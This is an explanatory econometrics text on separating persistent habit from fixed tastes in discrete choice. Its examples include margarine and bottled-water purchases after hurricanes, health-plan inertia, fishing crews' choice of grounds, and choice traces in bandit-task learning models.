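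One conclusion about prices still holds after the correction. In an earlier study, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi calculated that brand loyalty of the strength they found makes margarine cheaper, because firms compete harder for customers who will come back. In their calculation, loyalty raised prices only when it was about four times as strong, and the correction is much smaller than that.

A larger set of margarine purchases, from 1,829 households between 2006 and 2011, gave much the same pattern, with estimates of 0.65, 2.64 and 1.03. Simonov and colleagues suggest running both shortcuts as a quick check. If the two estimates agree, the starting brand probably doesn't matter, and if both are clearly above zero, there is probably some persistence. This rule is based on simulations rather than a proof, and it failed when the simulated households preferred to switch.

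### How the other weights move

Leaving out tastes or persistence also distorts the weights on prices and brands. In the example with no habits, suppose that a dollar off the price of A raises the log odds of buying it by 1 in every household. A's share rises from 90% to 96% among households that like it, and from 10% to 23% among the rest, so its overall share rises only from 50% to 60%. An analyst who ignores differences in taste would estimate a price weight of −0.39 instead of −1.

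Adding the last purchase to her model brings the price weight to about −0.6, because the last purchase roughly indicates a shopper's taste. But it also produces the false κ of about 1.5. She would think shoppers are more habitual and less sensitive to price than they are.

An analyst who allows for tastes but omits persistence will overestimate the weights on the brands. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) simulated two populations of shoppers in which each shopper has one favourite among three brands. The favourite leads the other brands by 1.67 in the first population, which has no persistence, and by 1 in the second, where persistence (κ) is 0.67. Both populations repeat about 65% of their purchases. An analyst who saw only that figure and assumed no persistence would overstate the second population's preference for its favourite by two thirds.

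Omitting persistence biases the estimated price weight in a direction that depends on how long the price change lasts. If A leads by 1 and κ is 2, a household buys A 85% of the time. Taking a dollar off A for one week raises that to 91%, and taking a dollar off permanently raises it to 97%. The correct price weight is −1, but an analyst who omits persistence would estimate about −0.6 from the one-week sale and −1.6 from the permanent reduction. The first estimate is too weak because having last bought B still keeps some households from switching during the sale. The second is too strong because each extra purchase of A makes later purchases of A more likely.

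### What happened after hurricanes

All the estimates from supermarket data so far rely on a model of tastes. An analyst could do without such a model if something outside the household's control changed its last purchase, as when the city closed the commuter's road. Levine and Seiler used hurricanes. Before a storm, people buy so much bottled water that some brands probably run out, and households have to take whatever is left.

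They studied 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. To find where people had prepared for a storm, they looked for counties with unusually high sales of at least two of three kinds of supplies: bottled water, canned soup, and batteries or flashlights. From those counties, they took a main sample of 2,201 households that bought water regularly and also bought some around the time of the storm. For comparison, they used 3,866 households from elsewhere.

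The data show the likely effects of empty shelves, though not the empty shelves themselves. Spending on water jumped the week before the storm and stayed high the week it hit. The share of brands that were new to a household rose from about 20% to 30%, but only from the week of the storm onwards. If people preferred other brands when preparing for a storm, the switching should have started when the extra spending did. The delay makes shortages a more likely explanation.

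The test compares a household's last purchase before the storm with its first purchase after it. If choices are independent, the chance that the two match doesn't depend on what the household bought in between, so the share of matches should return to normal as soon as the shelves are full. If each purchase influences the next, households that had to switch will sometimes stay with the new brand, and the share should recover only gradually.

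Before the storms, households repeated their last brand about 66% of the time. This share fell by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group in the week of the storm, and by 3 points in the week after. In the following four weeks, it was 1 point above normal, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point below to 3.3 points above. Levine and Seiler therefore found no evidence that the forced purchases affected later ones.

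They also fitted Simonov and colleagues' model to bottled water, using 272 other households whose prices they could reconstruct. The estimated κ was 1.23, slightly higher than for margarine. If that estimate were right, the share of matches should have been 4.6 points below normal in the four weeks after the storm, far outside the confidence interval. So the conflict isn't due to a lack of data, and shoppers don't seem to treat water differently from margarine when the same model is applied to both.

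Levine and Seiler think the storms provide better evidence than discounts. A discount may coincide with an advertising campaign or a better place on the shelf that lasts several weeks. Customers would then keep buying the brand after the discount ended, and the model would attribute this to their earlier purchase. Empty shelves are less likely to coincide with such changes. The storm test also works for any distribution of tastes and doesn't require an assumption about first purchases.

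One objection is that people may not treat a purchase before a hurricane like an ordinary one. Someone who takes the last case of an unfamiliar brand knows why she bought it, and may put it in the garage rather than drink it with dinner. Levine and Seiler found similar results for households that bought less water than average and for those that bought popular brands, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

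A more serious limitation is that one purchase may barely change a habit built up over years. Suppose that persistence depends on a household's last 20 purchases, and that a household with no preference between brands has bought A 20 times in a row. If this gives A a lead of 2, the household buys A again with probability 88%. After a single forced purchase of B, the lead falls to 1.8 and the probability to 86%. If shortages forced a fifth of households to switch, the overall share of matches would fall by only about half a point, too little for the test to detect. The storms are therefore good evidence against a strong effect of the last purchase alone, but they provide little evidence about slower habits.

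A longer interruption would be more informative. Levine and Seiler describe a study by Figueroa, Musalem and Noton (2021) of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and kept them off the shelves for several weeks. When the two brands returned, their market shares were lower than before, while smaller brands had gained share. Figueroa and co-authors interpret this as a change in how much people valued the brands. But several weeks of buying another beer could also have started a new habit, and market shares alone wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

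To separate a habit of choosing from a taste acquired through use, researchers need cases where people choose one thing and get another. Sudhir and Yang (2014) found such a case in car rental, where some customers received a different car from the one they had booked. If customers repeat their bookings out of habit, they should go back to the car they first chose. If driving a car makes them like it more, they should be more likely to book the one they drove.

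## Employees who stay in the same health plan

Researchers using supermarket data had to guess how a household's history had shaped its first recorded purchase. An employer can remove that history by replacing its health plans and making everyone choose again. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) uses records from a large American firm that did this to measure how strongly employees stick with the plan they already have.

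### A year without a default

In the year of the change, employees had to pick a plan. After that, anyone who did nothing kept the plan they had. Premiums changed substantially the next year, so many employees' existing plans were no longer the best choice for them.

Three of the new plans covered the same doctors and treatments, so an employee could move between them without losing her doctor. They differed only in the premium and in how much of a medical bill the employee had to pay, with deductibles of $250, $500 and $1,200 for a single person.

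Employees who joined the firm after the change chose a plan at the new premiums, with no default. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel's summary for a London School of Economics blog, compares them with employees who had joined a year earlier. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical demographically. The newer group was much less likely to have comprehensive insurance, whose premium had gone up, than the earlier group, which already had a default plan.

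This comparison doesn't require a model of tastes. Suppose that 60% of last year's recruits chose the comprehensive plan, and that only 30% of this year's recruits choose it at the higher premium. If the two groups have the same mix of tastes and nobody has any inertia, 30% of last year's recruits should have the plan now too. If 55% still have it, the other 25% have kept it only because it was the default. The analyst has to compare whole groups. People who already have the comprehensive plan probably like it more than most, so looking only at them would bring back the margarine problem.

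For some employees, the comprehensive plan became worse than another plan whatever happened to their health, because its extra premium was more than the most it could save them in medical bills. Handel found 559 such employees who had chosen the plan before it became worse. The next year 89% of them kept it, which cost them an average of at least about $370 each. A year after that, about three quarters of those who remained at the firm still had it.

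### Inertia in dollars

Handel turned these patterns into a dollar figure by fitting a choice model to about 2,000 employees who stayed in this family of plans. He used past medical claims to predict how large each family's bills might be. In the model, the employee chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

−(1/ρ) exp(−ρx)

where x is the money she has left after premiums and medical bills, and ρ measures her risk aversion. If the plan is the one she already has, the model adds K dollars to x. K is the persistence coefficient κ converted into money. It is absent in the year of the forced choice and for new employees, so their choices reveal ρ, and the choices of everyone else then reveal K.

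K averaged $2,032 a year. In the model, K is a threshold, so the average employee stays unless another plan is better by about $2,000. If the other plan is better by $400, she stays and loses $400. The blog summary describes K as money that consumers forgo because of inertia, which is easy to misread as the amount they lose.

Leaving K out would distort the estimate of risk aversion. Suppose an employee with ρ = 0.0002 can avoid a 20% chance of a $2,000 bill by buying the comprehensive plan. The protection is worth $469 to her, so she buys it for an extra $450. The next year the extra premium rises to $900 and she stays by default. An analyst who ignores the default needs a ρ of nearly 0.0012, about six times the true value, to explain why she pays so much. The analyst would then predict that she refuses an even bet of winning $1,000 or losing more than $450, when she would actually accept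 a possible loss of up to $830.

The analyst would underestimate the risk aversion of an employee who stayed in a high-deductible plan after comprehensive insurance became a bargain. At Handel's firm, comprehensive insurance became more expensive, so she would mostly overestimate risk aversion. No value of ρ can explain why people stay in a plan that is worse at every level of medical spending, so she would also have to conclude that employees choose very carelessly. Handel and Jonathan Kolstad (2015) later surveyed employees about what they knew of their plans. The researchers' estimate of risk aversion fell once they accounted for employees' poor information and the hassle of changing plans.

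### Bounds that leave tastes free

Most analysts don't have a year in which everyone has to choose afresh. Honoré and Kyriazidou's method requires periods with matching prices, which are rare in health insurance. Pakes, Porter and colleagues developed a method for ordinary records in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (2021), and applied it to Commonwealth Care, a subsidised insurance programme for people on low incomes in Massachusetts. They let each person have any taste for each plan, and assume only that these tastes stay fixed over the two or three years they compare.

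The method looks for people who changed plans and then changed their minds. Take everyone in plan C, and suppose that some of them move to plan D. The next year, D's premium rises by Δ dollars relative to C's. With only these two plans,

if the share of movers who stay in D is smaller than the share of C's members who moved there, then K < Δ/2.

This follows from comparing the two choices of someone who moved from C to D. The K dollars were attached to C in the first year and are attached to D in the second, so D has gained 2K relative to C. It has also lost Δ because its relative premium rose, while her taste for each plan cancels out. If 2K were at least as large as Δ, she would be at least as likely to choose D as she was the year before. Differences in taste between people only strengthen the argument, because those who moved to D probably like it more than those who didn't. For example,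 if 10% of C's members move to D, D's relative premium then rises by $300, and only 8% of the movers stay, K must be below $150.

Pakes and colleagues get a lower bound by reversing the argument. They look for people who left a plan when its premium rose and were slow to return even after it became cheaper than it was before the increase.

The method also assumes that the random part of each person's choice has the same distribution every year and doesn't carry over from one year to the next. If something unobserved does carry over, such as a long illness, the method attributes the resulting persistence to K. Pakes and colleagues chose this assumption so that their upper bound would be hard to overturn.

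They then estimated K on the same programme's records in several ways.

| Method | K, in dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Logits that restrict how tastes vary | 987 to 1,527 |
| Logit with free tastes | 591 |
| Free tastes and no assumed shape for the random part | 102 to 186 |
| The same, using only comparisons with each person's first choice | above 600, with no upper bound |

The most detailed restricted logit had about 250 parameters and included which hospitals each patient had already used, but its estimate was still $987. When tastes were left unrestricted, the range fell to $102–$186, with a 99% interval of $78 to $450. Members paid $575 to $740 a year on average, so the restricted models imply that people would pass up a saving larger than their whole premium rather than change plans.

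The low range is less secure than it appears in the table. The inequality limits the upper bound only when many movers leave again. In 2012, when the largest plan, run by Boston Medical Center, raised its average premium from $701 to $1,171, 17% of its continuing members left. It then cut the premium to $554, and fewer than a third of those who had left came back. These averages easily satisfy the inequality, so the upper bound seems to depend on smaller groups with unusually many reversals. When Pakes and colleagues estimated K separately by income, they found $240–$257 for the poorer members and $408–$432 for the better-off ones. Both ranges lie above the one for the whole sample, which therefore can't be an average of the two.

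The last row of the table casts doubt on using new entrants to solve the problem. Pakes and colleagues blame a lack of statistical power, which explains the missing upper bound better than it explains the lower bound of $600. Another possible explanation is that tastes change after people join. The first-choice method of Pakes and colleagues assumes that newcomers already know how much they like each plan. If a member later comes to trust a doctor whom only her plan covers, the method counts that attachment as part of K because it didn't exist when she made her first choice.

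This is less of a problem for Handel, because his three plans covered the same doctors. In Massachusetts the rules standardised almost everything except the doctors and hospitals in each plan, so differences in taste could explain much more of the persistence there than at Handel's firm. His $2,032 estimate could therefore be roughly right for his employees even if $186 is the limit for people in the Massachusetts programme. The two populations also had very different incomes and premiums.

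A calculation by Pakes and colleagues shows why a lower K can't just be substituted into an existing model. They lowered K to $186 in the restricted logits and predicted the effect of the 2012 premium rise. The predicted share of Boston Medical Center fell from 36% to between 3% and 5%, whereas the original logits predicted about 29%, and 83% of the plan's continuing members actually stayed. If K doesn't explain why those members stayed, their tastes must, but the bounds, like Chamberlain's method, don't show how tastes are distributed. Pakes and colleagues therefore offer the calculation only as a sign that the size of K matters.

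### What the dollars mean

Suppose K is $2,000 and an employee's plan is, on paper, $600 a year worse for her than another. Whether the employer should intervene, and how, depends on why she stays. The table shows her gain or loss in the first year.

| Why she stays | If the employer moves her | If the employer makes her choose |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the form is worth $2,000 to her to avoid | gains $600 | loses $1,400 |
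| Her plan has something worth $2,000 to her that the other lacks | loses $1,400 | no change |
| She doesn't think about it | gains $600 | gains $600 |
| She renews out of habit | gains $600 | gains $600 if the form breaks the habit |

All four employees make the same choices as long as the default stays in place. The first two face a real burden that belongs in the reward function, but the burden differs between them, and the employer can remove only the paperwork.

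Handel (2011) is titled *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, but the published article's title replaces "switching costs" with "inertia", a word that leaves the cause open. Handel's evidence makes it hard to believe that paperwork is the main cause. Some employees put money into a tax-free account for medical expenses, which they have to renew every year, so they are already dealing with their benefits when they could change plans. Their K is only about $550 lower than that of other employees. They may also be better organised, in which case paperwork explains even less of the difference.

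A real cost of this size is even less plausible if employees plan ahead. Handel's model compares plans one year at a time. An employee who expects to save $2,000 a year for three years by switching would gain about $5,700 at γ = 0.95. If she planned ahead and still didn't switch, switching would have to cost her more than that.

Pakes and colleagues found that K was much lower for sicker members. Among the better-off half, it was $120–$216 for those in worse health and $432–$528 for the rest. This pattern fits inattention best, because sick people have more reason to look at their insurance. Paperwork is no easier for them, and attachment to a doctor should make them more reluctant to switch plans. Pakes and colleagues don't claim to identify the cause, which they say may take a more detailed model.

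Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl (2021) showed how such a model can separate inattention from a switching cost. An attentive person cares only about the difference between premiums, so a $100 rise in her own premium should have the same effect as a $100 cut in every other premium. An inattentive person may notice only the rise, because her insurer's letter mentions it. Suppose half of those who compare plans would switch in either case, and 40% compare plans after a rise in their own premium but only 20% after a cut elsewhere. Then 20% switch in the first case and 10% in the second. A switching cost alone can't produce that gap. The argument assumes that a rise in her own premium doesn't affect her in some other way, such as by making her angry with the insurer.

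Florian Heiss, Daniel McFadden and co-authors (2021) used a two-stage model to study Medicare Part D, the American programme that covers prescription drugs for older people. In the first stage a person either pays attention or doesn't, and in the second only those who paid attention choose a plan. They concluded that inattention was an important source of inertia but that switching costs also contributed, particularly for people who were less able or willing to choose carefully.

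The most direct evidence comes from people who never chose their default. Medicare assigns some low-income beneficiaries to drug plans at random, and Zarek Brot-Goldberg and co-authors (2023) compared those whose assigned plan suited them with those whose plan didn't. The two groups were almost equally passive, even when the default plan led people to take substantially fewer drugs. People facing a switching cost should be more likely to act when the default is bad, and so should people who save attention for when it matters, like the agent of Steiner and colleagues. A habit of choosing the same plan can't explain the passivity either, since the beneficiaries hadn't chosen their plan. These beneficiaries had low incomes and heavily subsidised insurance, so employees at a large firm might respond more to a bad default.

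If this explanation is right for most people, the analyst should leave most of K out of the reward when judging welfare. She can give useful advice without knowing the exact share. If K is $2,032 and an employee's current plan is $600 worse than the alternative, switching helps the employee as long as the loss she would really suffer from it is less than 30% of K. If K is $186, switching helps her whatever the cause of K. But the lower estimate comes with larger differences in taste, and the employee may be in the plan that looks worse because she likes it. Pakes and colleagues suggest that these tastes may come from loyalty to particular doctors, local advertising or the advice of relatives. The reward should clearly include loyalty to a good doctor but not a mistaken belief picked up from an advertisement.

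The distinction also affects policy. Regulators often send reminders to encourage people to switch. Pakes and colleagues cite Dafny, Ho and Varela (2013), who argue that if people stay mainly because their tastes differ, offering a wider variety of plans may be better.

Even if inertia is entirely a mistake, reducing it can leave people worse off as a group. Handel simulated a policy that reduced inertia and found that consumers gained as long as premiums stayed fixed. But the employees who gain most from leaving a comprehensive plan tend to be healthy. When they leave, the average medical bill of those who remain rises, which raises the premium and drives more people out. This is called adverse selection. When Handel let premiums respond, the same policy lowered consumer welfare and doubled the existing loss from adverse selection.

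## Fishing crews who return to the same grounds

Handel could look up the premium of every health plan, but fisheries economists have to estimate, usually from past catches, what a crew expected to earn on a ground when it left port. They generally find that crews go where they expect to earn more, but also return to grounds they fished before. Economists call the second effect tradition, though some of it may reflect revenue that the crew expected but the estimates missed.

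In H. Scott Gordon's classic theory of fishing, boats spread out until profit rates are the same on every ground. If one ground is more profitable, more boats go there until the advantage is gone. The theory does not account for tradition. Holland and Sutinen (2000), in *Location Choice in New England Trawl Fisheries: Old Habits Die Hard*, argue that it relies on inaccurate assumptions and often leads to false conclusions.

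### Modelling the choice of ground

Most studies use the logit with a persistence term, extended to several grounds and more than one kind of memory. A typical version gives ground a the value

λ( w₁ R(a) + w₂ D(a) ) + κ₁ M(a) + κ₂ Y(a)

Here R is expected revenue and D is the distance from port. M is the share of the crew's trips last month that went to ground a, and Y is the share in the same month last year. Tidd and co-authors (2012), for example, studied North Sea beam trawlers. They measured expected revenue by the past value of the catch per unit of fishing effort, and experience by where the vessels had fished before.

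A conditional logit makes odd predictions about closures. Suppose a crew makes 40% of its trips to one cod bank, 20% to another and 40% to a scallop bed. If the first cod bank closes, the model keeps the other two in the same proportion, so it predicts that two thirds of all trips will go to the scallop bed. A crew with cod nets on board would more likely go to the other cod bank. A *nested logit* allows for this by grouping similar grounds and letting the unobserved parts of their payoffs be correlated.

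Holland and Sutinen fitted a nested logit to choices made aboard large New England trawlers to test a behavioural model drawn from ethnographic interviews with skippers. Their companion paper, *An empirical model of fleet dynamics in New England trawl fisheries* (1999), covers more than 400 vessels and predicts the species group and location of each trip from average revenue rates in earlier periods and the vessel's own past behaviour. In *Thirty years of fleet dynamics modelling using discrete-choice models* (2016), Girardin, Hamon and colleagues report that the data run from 1990 to 1993, and cite the companion paper as evidence that crews follow both their habits and expected revenue.

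A weak response to revenue wouldn't by itself refute Gordon. If boats had already evened out profits across grounds, the remaining differences would be small and mostly noise, so an analyst would find little response to them even if every crew cared only about money.

### Tradition and revenue in 61 case studies

Girardin and colleagues reviewed 61 case studies from 26 papers, with data from 1976 to 2010. All 61 included expected revenue, and 43 included tradition. Both usually matter, and the review's test statistics imply that 56 of 59 revenue coefficients and 39 of 42 tradition coefficients were positive.

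The reviewers compared tradition with revenue by dividing each coefficient by its standard error to get its t-value, then taking the ratio of tradition's t-value to revenue's within each model. Tradition's t-value was typically two to three times as large, depending on the type of logit.

The t-values for tradition are two to three times as large as those for revenue, but this ratio doesn't measure how much revenue a crew would give up to return to its usual ground. A t-value depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely the analyst can estimate it, and a logbook records past visits far more accurately than expected revenue. Where a study had several measures of tradition, the reviewers kept the one with the largest t-value, which tended to raise tradition's t-value relative to revenue's in studies with only one measure of revenue. Three papers also supplied 29 of the 61 case studies.

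The ratio varied between fleets. In conditional logits, it was about 6 for crews that catch bottom-dwelling species with nets, pots and other passive gear, and about 2.4 for those that use trawls or dredges. For fleets that catch open-water fish such as tuna, tradition and revenue scored about the same, although at most three case studies support that figure. Girardin and colleagues suggest that boats with passive gear are mostly small and have to stay near the coast, while open-water fish move around, so crews have to search for them.

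The reviewers stress that "tradition" in these studies only means repeating past behaviour. A crew may return because it knows the ground, because everyone in its community fishes there, or because going elsewhere would require new gear. It may also return because the ground is profitable in ways the analyst's revenue figure doesn't include.

### Guessing what a crew expects to earn

Suppose a crew chooses between East Bank and West Bank like the noisy payoff-seeking agent from the simulated records. It has no habit and takes the better bank 90% of the time, and between trips there is a 5% chance that the better bank switches. This time the analyst has an estimate of which bank is better, but it is sometimes wrong. She fits a logit that predicts the crew's choice from her estimate and the crew's last choice.

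| How often her estimate is right | Payoff weight | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 0.23 | 1.29 |

An analyst whose estimate of which bank is better is right four times out of five would conclude that tradition outweighs revenue for a crew that has no tradition. The crew's last choice helps predict the next one because it reflects information about which bank is better that her estimate partly misses.

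Seasons cause similar trouble. Suppose East Bank is better from April to September and West Bank is better the rest of the year, and the crew again takes the better bank 90% of the time. The analyst uses last month's revenue to estimate this month's, which misidentifies the better bank every April and October. If she also includes the crew's choice in the same month last year, she gets a weight of 0.78 on revenue and 1.24 on last year's choice. Using revenue from the same month last year instead would bring the weight on last year's choice down to 0.

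It matters which past catches the analyst uses, and she usually has to choose them before fitting the model. *Incorporating Information and Expectations in Fishermen's Spatial Decisions* (2004) instead tests which information crews in Hawaii's longline fishery use to form their expectations.

Girardin and colleagues found that trawlers and dredgers followed last year's pattern more than last month's, which could reflect either seasonal tradition or the seasonal availability of fish. The result also depends on the model. In their conditional logits, the t-value for recent visits was less than half that for last year's visits, but in mixed logits, which let tastes differ between crews, the two were about equal.

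Bad revenue estimates probably don't explain all of the persistence, though. Distance from port is easy to measure, so if poor measurement were the main reason for revenue's low score, costs should score much higher. They scored somewhat higher in the review, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Discrete Choice Modeling of Fishers' Landing Locations* (2022) also found strong state dependence in where vessels in northern Norway land and sell their catch, and it mattered more than expected revenue. Revenue may be easier to estimate for this decision, because an analyst has to estimate the price of a catch at a port rather than how many fish are on a bank. But skippers may still have reasons to be loyal to a buyer.

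### What the skipper knows

A skipper who has fished a bank for years knows things about it that aren't recorded in any logbook. Smith and Provencher (2003), in *Spatial Search in Commercial Fishing*, built a model in which this knowledge leads skippers to make choices that look habitual. They designed it for California's red sea urchin fishery, where owners operate their own boats and researchers can follow some of them day by day for up to ten years. Adult urchins stay in one place, so what a skipper learns about a patch remains useful for a while.

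In the model, a boat's expected revenue at a patch is a weighted average of its own past revenue there and the rest of the fleet's. Suppose the fleet averages $5,000 a trip at a patch, but one boat has averaged $6,000. If its owner gives her own trips half the weight, she expects $5,500. An analyst who uses the fleet average misses the extra $500 and, if the owner keeps going back, will attribute her choice to tradition.

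Learning of this kind is state dependence, but it works through expected payoff, so it isn't a habit. One way to tell them apart is to look at what a crew does after a poor catch. A crew that is learning becomes less likely to return, whereas a habit that ignores payoffs should strengthen as much as it would after a good catch.

Learning can also make an owner less likely to repeat the same choice. In Smith and Provencher's two-period example, an owner who thinks ahead and expects the same revenue from two patches chooses the one where revenue varies more, because she has more to learn there. Their model includes a discount factor for this reason, and if it is zero, owners still learn from their trips but never choose a trip in order to learn.

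Crews' knowledge of their grounds might explain why tradition scored lower in open-water fleets. What a crew learned about a school of tuna last month may be useless now, while knowledge of a reef or a wreck stays useful for years. But habits may also be weaker where crews have to keep moving, so the lower score is only modest evidence for the knowledge explanation.

A crew may also not know about some of the grounds in the model. Hicks, Holland and colleagues, in *Choice Sets for Spatial Discrete Choice Models in Data Rich Environments*, warn that listing the wrong options biases the estimates. Suppose there are ten equally good grounds, but each crew knows only two and picks one of them at random each trip. Each crew returns to its last ground half the time, but an analyst who thinks it chooses among all ten would expect it to return a tenth of the time. She would estimate κ at ln 9, or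 about 2.2, even though the crews have no habit and haven't rejected the other eight grounds.

Private information can also push the revenue weight up. Suppose West Bank would yield $4,000 on an average day and East Bank $6,000. Crews go to West Bank only when they hear that fishing there is good, so their logged catches there average $5,500. The analyst sees a gap of $500 instead of $2,000. If crews strongly prefer East Bank, she may conclude that they respond to very small differences in revenue. More data of the same kind won't remove this bias, because she sees catches only from the trips that crews chose to make.

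### After a closure or a new rule

A model with a large tradition term predicts well as long as little changes. Girardin and colleagues caution that it may overestimate how much crews will keep to their old habits when regulations or the environment change substantially, which is when a regulator most needs a forecast.

A recent simulation shows how well repetition can predict the behaviour of vessels with no habit. Dolder, Poos and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Fleet Dynamics Models for Predicting Fisher Location Choice*, simulated five fleets of 20 vessels that fished four species for 50 years. Each vessel first explored at random, then chose among the grounds it knew by their expected revenue and the cost of moving between them. They fitted several models to three years of data at a time and predicted the next two. In year 30 they closed the areas with the highest catch rates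 for one species.

Before the closure, the most accurate prediction was that each ground would keep its past share of the fishing. Its typical error was about 0.3 percentage points. Just after the closure, that error rose to 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for a logit model based on revenue and costs. Predictions from past shares gradually became more accurate than the logit again as the fleet settled into a new pattern.

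A tradition variable that predicts well in ordinary years is weak evidence of habit. The simulated vessels kept returning to the same grounds because those grounds stayed profitable. The rule's predictions were also easy to get right, because they covered only the share of the fleet at each ground, which can stay constant even if individual vessels swap grounds.

The form of the payoff mattered too. Dolder and colleagues fitted one logit with profit in money and another with the logarithm of revenue and costs relative to a reference ground. Before the closure, the first model's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the simulated shares, compared with 0.98 for the second model's. An analyst who chooses the wrong form therefore underestimates how much payoffs matter, even if she measures them without error.

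Evidence from a real change in the rules is harder to interpret. In *Catch shares drive fleet consolidation and increased targeting but not spatial effort*, Kuriyama, Holland and colleagues studied a trawl fishery that introduced catch shares, which give each participant a right to part of the total allowed catch. The fleet shrank and the remaining crews targeted species more selectively, but they didn't change where they fished. We would expect this if crews chose their grounds by tradition. But the usual grounds may also have been the best ones under both sets of rules, and a crew can change what it catches on the same ground by fishing at a different depth or time of day.

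A change in the price of fuel would be a cleaner test. Suppose a trip to West Bank burns 1,000 more litres than a trip to East Bank. If fuel goes up by 50 cents a litre, the extra cost of going to West Bank rises by $500, whatever the skipper knows about the fish there. As long as her knowledge and recent visits stay the same, the analyst can work out how much weight she puts on money from the change in her log odds of choosing West Bank over East Bank, without estimating the catch. The analyst still can't tell how much of the remaining attraction of the usual ground comes from knowledge and how much from habit.

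Regulators need to know why a crew returns to the same ground to work out how much closing it would cost the crew. Suppose $1,000 of revenue adds 0.5 on the logit scale and returning to the usual ground adds κ = 2. The crew then acts as though its usual ground were worth an extra $4,000 a trip. If it returns because it knows the ground, a closure could cost it up to that much per trip until it has learned another one. If it returns out of habit, it loses only the difference in revenue between the two grounds, and could even gain. If the analyst measured revenue badly, the $4,000 is probably too high, because the error raises the estimate of κ and lowers the estimated weight on revenue.

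## People and animals choosing between uncertain options

Fisheries economists have to guess what a crew expected to earn, but psychologists can set the rewards in their experiments, which ought to remove that source of error. Their standard experiment is the *bandit task*, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A person or an animal chooses repeatedly between two or more options, and each option gives a reward with a probability that only the experimenter knows.

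The subject has to learn which option is better, so her choices depend on what she expects at the time, which the experimenter can't observe. He has to calculate her expectations from a model of how she learns. If the model leaves out habit, he will mistake her habit for a peculiarity in how she learns.

### Values and choice traces

In *Dynamic response-by-response models of matching behavior in rhesus monkeys* (2005), Brian Lau and Paul Glimcher studied two monkeys choosing between options whose rewards changed from time to time without warning. Recent rewards influenced the next choice more than older ones did, as a theory of reward learning would predict. But to describe the monkeys' behaviour accurately, Lau and Glimcher also had to include the monkeys' past choices, whether or not those choices had been rewarded.

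Their approach became a standard regression. *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3* uses a version of it for animals that choose between a left and a right goal:

log( P(left) / P(right) ) = b + Σ ρ(j) · (reward on the left − reward on the right, j trials ago) + Σ κ(j) · (1 if left, −1 if right, j trials ago)

Each sum runs over the last ten trials, so there are 21 coefficients to estimate. Most studies of people use a learning model with far fewer parameters.

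In *Q-learning*, the subject has an expected payoff Q for each option. After she chooses A and receives r, she updates it:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α( r − Q(A) )

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and the *learning rate* α sets how far her expectation moves towards the new payoff. If α = 0.4 and she expects 0.5 from A, her expectation rises to 0.7 when A pays 1 and falls to 0.3 when it pays nothing. She then chooses using the Boltzmann formula, which psychologists call the *softmax*.

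A *choice trace* C tracks how often she has chosen each option lately. It follows the same kind of update, except that every choice counts as 1, whatever it pays:

C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the option she chose, and C ← C − τC for the others

With τ = 0.5, three choices of A in a row raise its trace from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, even if A never pays anything. Putting the two parts together gives

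log( P(A) / P(B) ) = λ( Q(A) − Q(B) ) + κ( C(A) − C(B) )

When τ = 1, the trace covers only the last choice and is the same as the persistence term from the earlier sections. When τ is smaller, older choices count too, as in a habit that builds up slowly.

### How a choice trace looks like optimism

Several experiments seemed to show that people learn more from good news than from bad. When researchers fitted models with separate learning rates for outcomes better than expected (α₊) and worse than expected (α₋), α₊ was larger. Kentaro Katahira (2018) showed in simulations that a learner with equal learning rates and a choice trace produces the same result if the analyst's model leaves out the trace.

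Suppose a subject expects a reward of 0.5 from both A and B, and that α = 0.4, λ = 5, κ = 1 and τ = 0.5. She chooses A for the first time. If she receives a reward of 1, her estimate of A's value rises by 0.2, which adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the log odds of choosing A again. If she receives nothing, the log odds fall by 1. In both cases the trace for A also rises by 0.5, which adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the log odds. The log odds of repeating A are therefore 1.5 after a reward and −0.5 after no reward, which correspond to probabilities of 82% and 38%.

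An analyst who doesn't know about the trace sees that a win moves the subject by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. With λ = 5, he can reproduce both numbers exactly by setting α₊ = 0.6 and α₋ = 0.2, so he concludes that good news affects her three times as much as bad news.

The two explanations differ in what she expects. With learning rates of 0.6 and 0.2, she would value an option that is rewarded half the time at 0.75 on average. She would repeat her choices because she overrates them, so telling her the true odds might stop her. With equal learning rates and a trace, her expectations are right on average, so knowing the odds wouldn't remove the habit.

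In some experiments, the subject also sees what the other option would have paid. The trace then makes her seem to learn less from wins than from losses on the option she rejected. In the example, a win for B moves her towards B by 0.5, while a loss for B moves her towards A by 1.5. Psychologists call the whole pattern *confirmation bias*, because the subject appears to learn most from outcomes that support her choice.

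After one choice the two explanations are observationally equivalent. After two choices of A, they predict slightly different chances of a third:

| Payoffs of the two choices | Equal learning rates with a trace | Unequal learning rates without one |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then win | 91% | 89% |
| Loss, then win | 76% | 79% |
| Win, then loss | 59% | 67% |
| Loss, then loss | 30% | 29% |

Only a win followed by a loss produces a sizeable difference. The subject with unequal learning rates hardly reacts to the loss, so the earlier win still influences the next choice. An analyst would need about 150 such sequences for the difference to reach two standard errors, and these experiments usually have only 200 to 400 trials per person in total.

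Katahira proposed a test based on this difference. With equal learning rates, an early win in this example adds 1.2 to the log odds whatever the next outcome is. With unequal rates, it adds 0.8 if the next outcome is a win and 1.6 if it is a loss. An analyst can look for that interaction with a regression, without fitting a learning model.

### Does the bias survive?

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) made the most detailed claim of a bias. They considered persistence, the tendency to repeat earlier choices, but modeled only the effect of the last choice. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) compared that version with a gradual trace, in which the effect of each past choice fades over later trials.

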